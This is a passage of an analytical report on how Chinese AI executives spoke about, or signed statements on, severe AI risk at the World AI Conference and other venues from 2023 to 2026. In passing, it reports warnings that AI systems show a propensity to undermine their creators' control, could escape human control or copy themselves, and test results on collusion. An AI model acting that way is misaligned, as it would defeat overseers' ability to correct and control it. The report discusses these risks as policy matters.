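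No model crossed a red line, but the testers found that newer models' safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling. They also said the biological and chemical results needed more detailed study.

Company heads had these concrete results to discuss. Eight of the 18 models tested came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but none came from MiniMax or SenseTime, whose chief executives spoke at the main forum. Elmgren and colleagues considered the report a significant step for China, though they judged Chinese work in this area far less developed than American or British work. They also noted that the report used British testing software.

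Zhou presented the laboratory's safety work and a five-level scale for AGI at the scientific plenary. At the fourth level, a system would outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields, and Zhou said it would need the ability to reflect on its own behaviour. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) listed "security technology architectures" sixth among seven areas of new work. It did not describe any severe risk and left out most of what the laboratory said about danger.

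Shanghai AI Lab continued the work after the conference. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updated five of the seven areas and tested ways to reduce the risks, but left out biological and chemical dangers and collusion. Z.AI, the developer previously called Zhipu AI, later joined similar work. It produced *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, and three of the contributors were from Z.AI. Open-weight models are ones anyone can download and run. This was cooperation between staff on a document rather than a warning from a chief executive, but it shows that a Chinese AI company could put its name to work on severe risk.

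### Former executives and one current founder

At the main forum in 2025, Eric Schmidt said he wanted China and the United States to agree on red lines for dangerous AI behaviour. According to *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态*, a China Electronics News report by Song and Chen (2025), he cited Henry Kissinger on common goals and suggested that the two countries could build trust as they had when they established diplomatic relations. He also supported staff exchanges and cooperation to stop dangerous technology from spreading.

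Harry Shum, formerly of Microsoft, agreed with Schmidt on the need for human control and proposed joint basic research and regular talks on specific topics. Shum was less specific than Schmidt in the published summaries about what might go wrong, so he gets a 1. His case suggests that executives don't necessarily speak more boldly after leaving a company.

The main exception among current Chinese company heads is StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo, who signed the Shanghai Consensus, a warning about deception and loss of control. It came out of the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The Consensus said some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The other signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and scientists from the Shanghai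 AI Lab.

The statement called for developers to provide evidence that their systems were safe, for red lines that countries could verify, and for research into AI that is safe by design. It would score a 4 as a remark. A year earlier, StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, had promised at WAIC to keep making models bigger and stronger, so leaders of the same company could support both rapid progress and a warning about loss of control.

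Zhu's signature should not raise the executives' grade for 2025, though, because the meeting ended the day before WAIC opened and he was endorsing a shared text. Signing with a Nobel laureate and a former vice foreign minister also left him much less exposed than giving the same warning alone in front of customers would have. Still, his signature is good evidence that a Chinese founder could publicly associate himself with the subject.

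### How much the forum counts can show

Concordia AI counted 15 safety and governance forums in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Yuan gave the planned total for 2025 as 100 forums, which would put the share at 16 per cent, up from 14 per cent in 2024. An increase of one forum is too small to count as a trend, and Concordia AI called the level roughly consistent.

The count shows that anyone who wanted to discuss safety had plenty of possible venues in both years. It doesn't show how many speakers discussed severe risk, because "safety and governance" might also cover data protection or technical standards, and a long forum with 26 speakers counts the same as a short panel. Someone else could also classify borderline sessions differently than Concordia AI did and reach a different total.

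Concordia AI was involved in the events it described. It hosted a safety forum in both years, co-wrote the Shanghai AI Lab's framework and helped with the technical report. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai Consensus. It discloses these roles, but it chose the speakers for its forums and the remarks for its summaries, so its accounts probably make severe risk look more prominent at WAIC than it seemed to an ordinary visitor. Xinmin Evening News independently reported the warnings at the 2024 plenary, and recordings exist of Concordia AI's 2024 forum and the 2025 safety plenary.

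This bias is less likely to explain the absence of company heads, since Concordia AI would benefit from publishing a sharp warning from one. The speaker list does not show whether it invited any company heads who declined. Concordia AI's account of the July 2026 forum again highlighted scientists and policy figures, including Bengio and Zhou, and none of the five people it highlighted was a company head.

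### Did the programme keep executives away from the subject?

The 2024 programme largely separated company heads from the detailed discussion of severe risk. The separation was weaker in 2025, and all three years had exceptions.

| Exception | What happened | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Yu Kai, Horizon Robotics, 2023 | Discussed AI ethics and governance with Yann LeCun | Uncertain, because reports omit Yu's own views |
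| Zhang Wang, SenseTime, 2024 | Spoke about governance as head of the company's ethics committee | Small, since the remarks scored only a 1 |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax, and Xu Li, SenseTime, 2025 | Shared the main forum with Hinton and Zheng Nanning | Large, because neither warned of severe risk despite the setting |
| Zhu Yibo, StepFun, 2025 | Signed a warning about loss of control | Large for what he endorsed, but away from the WAIC stage |
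| Industry representatives, 2025 | Attended a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination | Unknown, because the rules barred anyone from attributing remarks |

Concordia AI co-hosted the workshop listed in the last row, which took place on the sidelines of WAIC. People from companies may have talked frankly about severe risk there, but the public record would not show it.

The case of Yan and Xu is the strongest evidence that the programme was only part of the explanation. Song and Chen's article reflects the division between speakers at the main forum. It quotes Yan on unexpected uses of AI, such as reading ancient scripts and designing telescopes, while the comments on safety and control come from Hinton, Schmidt, Shum, Yao and Zhou.

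The programme may still have reinforced the pattern. Organisers presumably invite people who already have something to say about a session's topic, so company heads who avoid discussing severe risk in public probably receive few invitations to speak about it.

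## Did executives say or sign stronger things outside the conference?

If WAIC itself kept company heads from talking about severe risk, they should have been franker elsewhere. A few were, though mostly by signing statements that others had written. The clearest spoken warning came from Baidu's Robin Li in 2023, at another state-backed event.

### Robin Li at the Zhongguancun Forum

Li spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 26 May 2023, six weeks before that year's WAIC. The forum is a gathering of technology leaders, and Xi Jinping sent it a congratulatory letter. Most of Li's speech was about the benefits of large models, but he also raised the possibility of developments that would harm humanity and called for people to prevent a loss of control over advanced AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* described this as, to Concordia's knowledge, the first public reference to loss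 of control by the chief executive of a major Chinese tech company.

The remark scores a 4 on the risk scale, higher than anything a Chinese executive said at WAIC between 2023 and 2025. It was a small part of an optimistic speech, and Concordia AI's summary doesn't explain how Li thought people might lose control.

He proposed that the countries with advanced AI cooperate under rules inspired by Xi's foreign-policy slogan about a "community of common destiny for humankind". He also compared global competition to a card game in which only those who reach the table have any say. His warning was therefore also an argument for giving China a part in writing the rules, which made it easier to deliver at a state-backed event.

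Li borrowed the slogan from Xi, but he had less official precedent for the warning. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", but that was on 18 July, more than seven weeks later. The debate abroad is more likely to have influenced Li, since an open letter in March had called for a pause in giant AI experiments.

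### Other state-backed events in China

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, was talking mostly about workplace software when he advised keeping large models "in a cage" that July. According to Shen, he told government bodies and companies to run language models separately from their existing business and treat them as a "co-pilot", because the models were still unreliable. He said a model built into a company's operations straight away "could be hard to restrain". That wording is ambiguous, so the statement scores a 2. Zhou also runs a security company, which stands to gain from cautious customers. The Cyberspace Administration, one of WAIC's hosts, also co-organised the Beijing conference where he spoke, so the regulator's involvement didn't stop him from using a vivid image.

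Zhou was milder in November at the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. Tsinghua University's *Industry experts call for AI governance, cooperation* (2023) reports that he asked for better cybersecurity technology and more products to protect personal information. Yang Yuanqing, chairman and chief executive of the computer maker Lenovo, said that generative AI had brought efficiency and convenience but that privacy and data security remained challenges. Both remarks score a 2, though that is generous for Zhou's, because he talked more about remedies than about the harm.

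Both men spoke at Wuzhen after China had launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, at the start of November. They could have cited official support for a much stronger statement, but they talked about data protection instead. Executives at WAIC 2024 similarly largely ignored the Shanghai Declaration's section on safety.

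Two years later DeepSeek sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, to the same conference. He isn't an executive by the definition used here, but he shared the stage with the chief executives of five other companies, including the robot maker Unitree. RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes him as "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about how it might affect society. He expected AI to threaten jobs within five to ten years. He said it could take over the rest of people's work within ten to 20 years, and that technology companies would then have to act as society's "defender".

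Chen gets a 2 because the scale ranks the harm a speaker describes, and job losses don't count as severe risk. But he may have taken a bigger political risk, which the scale doesn't measure, than Li did with the statement that scored a 4. In an opinion column, *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, Thorbecke (2025) argued that Beijing had spent years trying to suppress discussion of the subject. A forecast of mass unemployment raises awkward questions for a government now, whereas officials can treat runaway machines as a future danger.

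DeepSeek's standing may also have protected him. A less favoured start-up might have been more careful, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had attended a televised meeting with Xi in February, and the government was presenting the company as a symbol of Chinese strength.

### Robin Li in Paris and in *Time*

On 22 May 2024, a year after his warning in Beijing, Li spoke at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris. Fan (2024), in *Baidu CEO talks AI at 2024 VivaTech*, reports that he feared instead that AI was not improving fast enough. "It's too slow," he said. Li also put AGI more than ten years away. That forecast is ungraded, but it may help explain why he didn't treat loss of control as urgent.

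The entry for Paris is "none reported", because China Daily published selected remarks rather than a transcript. Those remarks closely resemble what he told WAIC six weeks later, when he again argued that applications mattered more than the models themselves.

Li discussed the drawbacks of AI more directly in a January 2026 interview with *Time*. *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026) reports that he contrasted China's practical approach with an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI. He also acknowledged shared concerns about lost jobs and AI's energy use, which scores a 2. Li had raised loss of control at a state-backed forum in Beijing, but he was milder in both of his appearances before foreign audiences.

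### Eddie Wu's road to superintelligence

Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, spoke at Alibaba's own Apsara Conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. In the transcript, Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he calls AGI inevitable and only a step towards artificial superintelligence, which would surpass human intelligence and improve itself.

Wu divided the route into three stages. In the first, models learned from the written knowledge people had put online. In the second, which he thought had already begun, people set the goals and AI uses software and machines to reach them. Writing code is the crucial skill at this stage, because an agent that can build its own tools can do longer, more complicated jobs.

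In Wu's third stage, AI would overtake people. It would first need raw data from the physical world. When a carmaker plans a new car today, Wu said, an AI has mostly customer surveys to work with, but with all the data from the cars it might design a better one than any human team could. AI would also have to teach itself, by building its own training systems and redesigning its own architecture. Each interaction with the world would then slightly adjust the AI model.

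Two months before Wu's speech, Zheng Nanning told WAIC that AI in charge of its own training might escape human control. Wu described nearly the same development and asked how people would coexist with an intelligence greater than their own. He answered, "We are optimistic about the future", and predicted that AI could multiply the output of ten hours' work up to a hundredfold. The full transcript supports the speech's score of 0.

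Alibaba's chief executive did not mention safety, but the company had staff working on it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a January 2025 paper by Alibaba researchers on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI that is more capable than people in line with human aims. The researchers had two strong models debate each other so that a weaker model could learn to supervise more effectively.

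Wu had a commercial reason to make superintelligence sound attractive. He was promoting a three-year investment of 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in computing infrastructure. He expected only five or six cloud platforms of the necessary size to exist worldwide, and more customers would need one of them if demand for computing power grew.

In November Wu gave a similar account at the government-organised conference in Wuzhen. Zhang (2025), writing for TMTPost, reports that he described the stages leading to superintelligence and the "super AI cloud", but does not report any warning. Wu seems to have made the same sales pitch at a state-controlled event as he had at one he controlled himself.

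afraw (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, a newsletter essay, sees the September speech as a break with years of caution. Jack Ma criticised China's regulators in 2020, the planned share sale of Ant Group collapsed, and a wider campaign against technology companies followed. Many founders then avoided grand statements, the essay argues, until DeepSeek's success restored their confidence.

This is a plausible account of why Chinese executives were slow to make big predictions. Like the permission explanation, it treats political mood as the cause. But Li talked about losing control of AI in 2023, when executives were supposedly silent. And when the mood improved, Wu used the freedom to make a grand promise.

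### What Zhang Peng signed

Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, offers the best comparison between what an executive said and what he signed. In March 2024 he signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of the second International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing. The statement warns that the risks from misuse and loss of control could increase greatly as AI approaches or passes human intelligence. It would forbid any system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A spoken remark with the same content would score a 4.

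The signatories also called for governments to register AI training runs above a certain size, and for developers and funders to spend more than a third of research money on safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*.

Besides Zhang Peng, *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI, and Edward Tian, chairman of AsiaInfo, as signatories. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed. At least three Chinese company heads had thus endorsed a warning about loss of control four months before the Shanghai Declaration. On the second day, after the participants had agreed the text, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials reportedly responded with enthusiasm.

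Two months later, on 21 May, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among 16 that made promises at a summit in Seoul organised by Britain and South Korea. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to publish a safety framework that set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below them. If they could not do so, the companies promised in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text does not describe AI escaping human control, so it scores a 3.

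Zhang Peng's own comment that day was much weaker. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), he said that AGI brought a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" and that developers needed robust measures to align it with human values. This general assurance scores a 1. He made it in a foreign government's press release about safety, so neither a Chinese official host nor an unrelated topic can explain why it was mild.

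Singer (2025) says in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and cautions that their absence didn't necessarily mean they were uninterested. The UK government added more names to the list in February 2025, including 01.AI, the start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee (MLex, 2025). Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by early 2025.

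Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit were due to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Elmgren and colleagues wrote later that year that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. In *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed Zhipu's framework as published and its implementation as in progress that November. Both assessments may be correct, because publishing a framework is only the first part of the commitments.

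The strongest statement Zhang Peng signed came in October 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* quotes the text, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. "Controllably" is very unlikely to refer to chip supplies here, so the statement scores a 4.

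American company heads were more reluctant to sign. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight leading developers, and Zhang Peng was the only one of their chief executives to sign the statement. Some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud signed.

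Three weeks earlier, he had sounded relaxed about the same technology while launching a new Zhipu model. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* reports that he considered superintelligence too vague a concept to put a date on and expected AI to surpass people only in some respects by 2030. It mentions no warning from him. The two positions are compatible, but they suggest that signing did little to constrain his business in the short term, since a ban on something he did not expect to exist fully by 2030 would not have stopped him from selling the new model.

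### The Chinese industry's own commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. CAICT, which belongs to the same ministry, helped run the project. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, SenseTime, Tencent and Zhipu.

In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies promise to set up safety teams and have experts attack their models before release. They also promise to protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about their models' limits, and research new risks. CnAISDA released a revised version at WAIC's safety plenary in July 2025.

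| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | China, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese signatories | 1, later 3 | 17 | 22 |
| Limits on risk | Published thresholds for severe risks | "Realistic" baselines that each company sets | The same |
| If a model stays too dangerous | Do not develop or deploy it | No such promise | No such promise |
| Closest wording to severe risk | Risks that would be "intolerable" | "Uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Abuse in "high-risk scenarios" |
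| Grade | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Singer thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one, because both cover expert testing, openness and safety teams, sometimes in identical language. He saw the overlap as a possible basis for agreement among companies worldwide. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) called the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence", in which Western readers assume China means the same thing by AI safety as they do.

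Singer is more convincing on procedure, since a company that tests its models and publishes their limits could use the same staff and methods for either set of promises. The China Media Project's caution seems right on the dangers themselves. Two of the six Chinese commitments concern data and infrastructure, and none matches the Seoul promise to abandon a dangerous model. Singer noted this omission himself and suggested that red lines might look too restrictive to a government trying to encourage its AI industry.

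The phrase "uncontrollable elements" comes closest to describing loss of control. It appears in a list of research subjects beside bias and discrimination, so it could equally refer to a robot that behaves unpredictably or to one that nobody can stop.

The revision dropped even that phrase, the industry's one reference to the "uncontrollable", on the same day that the premier called for human control of AI. This counts against any theory in which companies copy official language. According to the text that Secrss reposted, companies would now assess the abuse of AI in new fields and prevent it in high-risk scenarios. A generous reader might give this a 3, but the text doesn't identify any of those scenarios. The companies also promised to join international discussions on safety and to help close the gap between people with and without AI skills.

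The five new signatories in 2025 were Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE, according to Concordia AI, which checked the project's website. They are mainly known for phones, network equipment and cybersecurity, so the increase is weak evidence about the leading model developers. StepFun was on neither the original list nor the 2025 one, although its co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai Consensus that week. Accounts conflict over DeepSeek. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that it was conspicuously absent from the second round, but Concordia AI's total of 22 includes all 17 original signatories, DeepSeek among them.

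CAICT followed up by asking companies to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's published risk policies as references. The website later listed 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic and uninformative about individual companies. Companies still had reason to take the request seriously because, as Singer notes, the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

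The commitments had no visible effect on what company heads said in Shanghai. MiniMax and SenseTime signed them seven months before their heads, Yan Junjie and Xu Li, spoke at WAIC's main forum, and neither man is on record mentioning them there.

### Host, year, speaker or form?

The table groups ten spoken remarks by five executives, and five signed texts, according to who hosted the event or drafted the words. It leaves out Chen Deli because he is a researcher.

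| Host or drafter | Spoken remarks | Signed texts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state bodies or groups they guide | Robin Li, May 2023: 4; Zhou Hongyi, July and November 2023: 2 and 2; Yang Yuanqing, November 2023: 2; Eddie Wu, November 2025: none reported | Industry commitments, 2024 and 2025: 2 and 2 |
| Foreign governments, media or trade fairs | Zhang Peng, May 2024: 1; Robin Li, May 2024: none reported; Robin Li, January 2026: 2 | Seoul commitments, 2024: 3 |
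| The speaker's own company | Eddie Wu, September 2025: 0; Zhang Peng, September 2025: none reported | None |
| Scientists or campaigners | None | Beijing red lines, 2024: 4; superintelligence statement, 2025: 4 |

Executives were, if anything, slightly bolder at Chinese state-backed events than abroad or at their own companies' events. But that difference depends heavily on one remark by Li. Without it, no remark at any of these events scored above a 2.

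The timing is evidence against the permission explanation. The only spoken statement rated 4 is also the earliest item in the table. It came before any premier had attended WAIC and before China had issued any of its major declarations on AI governance. Official language about risk grew stronger over the next two years, but the executives' remarks did not.

Knowing who is speaking also does little to predict how strong a warning will be. Li went from a warning rated 4 to no reported warning within a year. Zhang Peng signed a statement rated 3 and, on the same day, made one in his own words rated 1.

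Of the four predictors, form (whether a statement was signed or spoken) is the best, because most signed texts score higher than most speeches. But a signed text's grade also depends on who drafted it. Scientists and campaigners wrote the texts graded 4, two foreign governments arranged the one graded 3, and a group under ministry guidance produced those graded 2. An executive who signs accepts someone else's description of the danger alongside other signatories, and doesn't have to defend it in front of customers.

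Fifteen items are far too few to tell these influences apart, and they are not a random sample. Reporters and safety organisations tend to record striking remarks, so the executives' ordinary speeches were probably milder still. Even specialist collections have gaps. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American research institute MIRI, gathers statements by Chinese officials and scholars but includes neither Li's warning nor Zhang Peng's signatures.

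Judging by the signed texts, state support seems to have done more to increase the number of companies willing to mention safety than to make any of them describe a worse danger. A ministry-guided group persuaded 22 companies to sign a cautious document, while only a handful of businesspeople signed the scientists' much stronger statement in Beijing. The comparison is rough because the two groups didn't approach the same people.

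## How could a state-hosted forum loosen or restrict what executives say?

Chinese company heads said little about severe risk at WAIC between 2023 and 2025, although a few made or signed much stronger statements elsewhere. The possible political explanations are that official language may give executives permission to speak, while an official audience may make them cautious. But executives could also have kept quiet because of the session they were in, because of the products they were selling, or because they believed the danger was far off, as people might at a trade fair in any country.

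### Permission: repeating what leaders say

Chinese company heads can't look up the limits of acceptable speech, so they can use a leader's words as a safe example. Once the premier has said that people must control AI, a chief executive who says the same is only agreeing with him. The government may benefit too. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina collection that credible global leadership requires China to engage with concerns that other countries share. Companies that sound responsible would presumably help China do that.

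Research on other subjects confirms that Chinese companies repeat official language. Bloomberg's *Chinese Firms Rush to Embrace Xi's 'Common Prosperity' Slogan* (2021) counted at least 73 listed companies, including the food-delivery company Meituan, that had cited Xi Jinping's campaign against inequality in their earnings reports. Mueller, Wen and Wu's *Public Displays of Alignment* (2025) measured how closely firms' language followed the state's, and found that imitation was common but not universal, had increased over time, and was strongest in state-owned firms and strategic sectors. Azpúrua (2025), in *For Companies in China, Political Loyalty Comes at a Cost*, dates the start of the increase to 2015.

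Mueller and colleagues explain the imitation as a bargain. A firm publicly commits itself to the Communist Party's interests, and in return the Party doesn't seize its property. The commitment is costly because shares in firms that sounded more like the Party fell further after events that damaged the Party's reputation. AI is a strategic sector, so its companies should have more reason than most to sound like officials.

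Companies may also use patriotic language to please customers. According to Columbia Business School, a study of more than 41,000 annual reports found that Chinese firms nearly doubled their use of nationalist language between 2000 and 2020, and that firms using it earned higher returns on assets the following year. The researchers found no evidence that firms dependent on government subsidies used more of it.

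Firms do not all conform even when the Party demands it. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* examines a 2015 policy that required state-owned firms to write a larger role for the Party into their charters. By 2018, about 10 per cent of the listed state firms had not done so, while nearly 6 per cent of private firms had made the change voluntarily. So even if official permission affects what executives say, we should not expect every company head to repeat the premier's words.

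The permission explanation is limited because repeating an official phrase scores only a 1 on the risk scale. Meituan could praise common prosperity without calling its own service dangerous, but an AI company can't describe a loss of control without calling its own product dangerous. The official phrase also may not refer to severe risk. The China Media Project points out that the internet regulator's 2025 standards on AI *anquan* list 31 main risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 companies that signed the industry's safety commitments in December 2024 had contributed to those standards.

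### Caution: what happened to Jack Ma

Fear of punishment makes executives cautious. If officials who regulate a company are in the audience, its head has more to lose from an unwelcome remark than to gain from a memorable one. Officials don't need to punish people often to keep executives cautious, as long as executives remember one severe case.

One example is a speech Jack Ma gave on 24 October 2020 at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai. His payments company, Ant Group, was due to sell shares to the public within days. Ma admitted he had been torn about whether to speak, called the summit an "unofficial event" and invited listeners to forget his views if they made no sense. He then compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank safety, to a club for the elderly, accused banks of a "pawnshop mentality", and said regulators were good at controlling companies but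 bad at monitoring them.

*How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth and took Ant's mega IPO* (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020) reports that people close to Ma suggested he soften the speech because senior regulators would attend, but he refused. After the speech, the general office of the State Council, China's cabinet, sent Xi and other leaders a report on the public reaction. On 2 November regulators published draft rules for online lending. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale.

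Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, thought the lesson for every private entrepreneur was that the Party "can pull the rug out from under your feet at any time" (Bishop (2020), in *The Party steps on Ant; US election; Plenum documents; China punishes Australia*). Ma largely withdrew from public speaking. Four years later, when he spoke at Ant's 20th anniversary and encouraged staff to pursue AI, the headline still called it a "rare speech" (Chen (2024), in *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*).

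The case also fits awkwardly with the permission explanation. Ma quoted Xi twice in the speech, once to argue that good governance should lead to healthy development, but the quotations did not protect him. Quoting a leader probably does little to protect a speaker who does it to criticise the officials in the room.

Still, Ma's case is an imperfect parallel for a warning about AI. He argued that China paid too much attention to risk, and that it was too early to talk about systemic risk in Chinese finance because the country did not yet have a mature financial system. A company head who warned about AI escaping human control would be arguing nearly the opposite and giving regulators a reason to do more.

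Regulators also had reasons to act against Ant that were unrelated to the speech. Lending produced nearly 40 per cent of its revenue, but only 2 per cent of the loans it arranged were on its own balance sheet, so banks carried almost all the risk. Caixin's *Billionaire Jack Ma Pays High Price for Challenging Regulators* (2020) reports that officials were already working on the lending rules, and quotes a source who called it "only a matter of timing". After the speech, they worked overtime to finish the draft and made parts of it stricter. Chandler and McGregor (2020), in *Jack Ma's stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face*, also argued that wounded pride alone did not explain the stalled IPO. The speech seems to have brought forward a dispute that Ant would have faced anyway.

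Fear of officials does not easily explain which risks executives discussed at WAIC. Unemployment was probably the risk that worried officials most. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the Party is increasingly worried about the public's fear of losing work to AI. Yet lost jobs were among the few risks that company heads mentioned at WAIC. They did not discuss human control, which was apparently a safer subject, since the premier, Geoffrey Hinton and Zheng Nanning all discussed it on the main stage in 2025.

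Caution could, however, restrict what executives recommend. In September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower AI development, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The minister of state security had just published an essay on six main risks from AI, including threats to the political regime, Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. A careful company head could reasonably conclude that it was safe to name a danger but not to ask for a slowdown.

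In December 2026, Gao Wen, the laboratory director who spoke at Concordia AI's 2024 forum, called development "paramount" but accepted restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals, according to Kanchwala in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

### Programme: speaking to the subject of the session

Most speakers talk about what the organisers asked them to discuss. An executive on a panel about industrial AI would have to change the subject to raise human extinction, and moderators and other panellists rarely welcome that.

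The way China's government gets policy advice probably strengthens this division. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) writes that academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, whereas technology executives often dominate debates on AI policy in the United States. He adds that Chinese business leaders lack their American counterparts' "eagerness or ability to shape public debates". Organisers who want a speaker on AI risk would therefore naturally invite a professor.

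A Beijing conference in June 2024 suggests that the setting can strongly affect what executives say. According to Concordia AI, the heads of four leading start-ups gave their views on AI safety at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. Baichuan's chief executive compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, which scores at least a 3. Moonshot AI's chief executive said a model might have "its own intentions". Robin Li's 2023 warning was therefore not the only strong one spoken by a Chinese company head. Zhipu's Zhang Peng talked about safety commitments in Beijing but, as far as the reports show, not in Shanghai a few weeks later.

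This doesn't explain Li's own warning as well. He raised loss of control at the 2023 Zhongguancun Forum, where, by Concordia AI's count, none of the six AI sessions was on safety or governance. The programme also didn't stop Yan Junjie and Xu Li from responding to Hinton in 2025. It may even have been more a result of executives' silence than a cause of it.

### Commerce: what customers and investors want to hear

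Speakers at a trade fair benefit from making their products sound useful. Warnings are especially awkward for start-ups, which need investors as well as customers. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 about whether China was racing to build AGI, mentions that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained about investors who wanted quick profits. Allen Zhu, a prominent investor, had called believers in AGI "delusional" a year before, though DeepSeek's success almost changed his mind. An investor like Zhu would probably have found a warning about AGI fanciful, and one who took it seriously might have been too frightened to invest.

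DeepSeek offers some support for this explanation. ChinaTalk notes that it had no outside investment, only funding from its parent company, and a DeepSeek researcher later gave the starkest forecast of job losses at the 2025 Wuzhen conference. But this is only one case, and the researcher was not a company head.

Commercial interest may not always favour silence, because calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful. In September 2026, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, accused American companies of calling for a slowdown to protect their dominance while they prepared to sell shares. The accusation may be unfair, but the incentives do differ. A leading company could benefit if everyone slowed down, whereas companies trying to catch up, as most Chinese developers were, would lose their chance.

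The prospect of a share sale can also make executives talk more. AI Proem's *China's AI 'Six Dragons' Mapped Out Ambitions and Caution in Wuzhen* suggests that founders spoke openly in Wuzhen partly because local officials encouraged them and partly because of interest in possible listings.

### Belief: perhaps they weren't worried

Some executives may have said little about catastrophe because they didn't expect one. Robin Li said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. If a company head thinks today's models are too weak to cause mass harm, a general promise of safety may reflect what they really think.

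Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made the clearest statement of this kind in September 2026. He suggested that American labs, which have far more computing power, might perceive risks that Chinese developers could not, and that Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they could perceive them too. Stan (2026), in *'Speed up their pace'*, adds that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab accepted the premise, since people in American labs may see more dangerous behaviour. Xu also wanted to balance developing AI with managing its risks.

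The remark is useful but hard to take entirely at face value, because Huawei sells AI chips and would benefit if Chinese labs built AI faster. Xu's conclusion also matched the government's opposition to a slowdown.

Surveys suggest that many people in China are not very worried about AI. Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, and 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes a New York Times article on a KPMG survey in which 69 per cent of people in China, but only 35 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The article suggests that government and industry leaders may have shaped these attitudes through how they talk about AI. If so, public optimism is partly a result of executives' silence about risk and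 can't fully explain that silence.

Beliefs about AI risk also can't explain every executive's silence. According to ChinaTalk, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, saw AGI as the only goal worth pursuing over the coming decade, but also raised the possibility of a model with its own intentions. Zhang Peng signed several warnings. Both men had evidently thought about the danger, so they must have had other reasons for not discussing it at WAIC.

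### Why timing alone proves little

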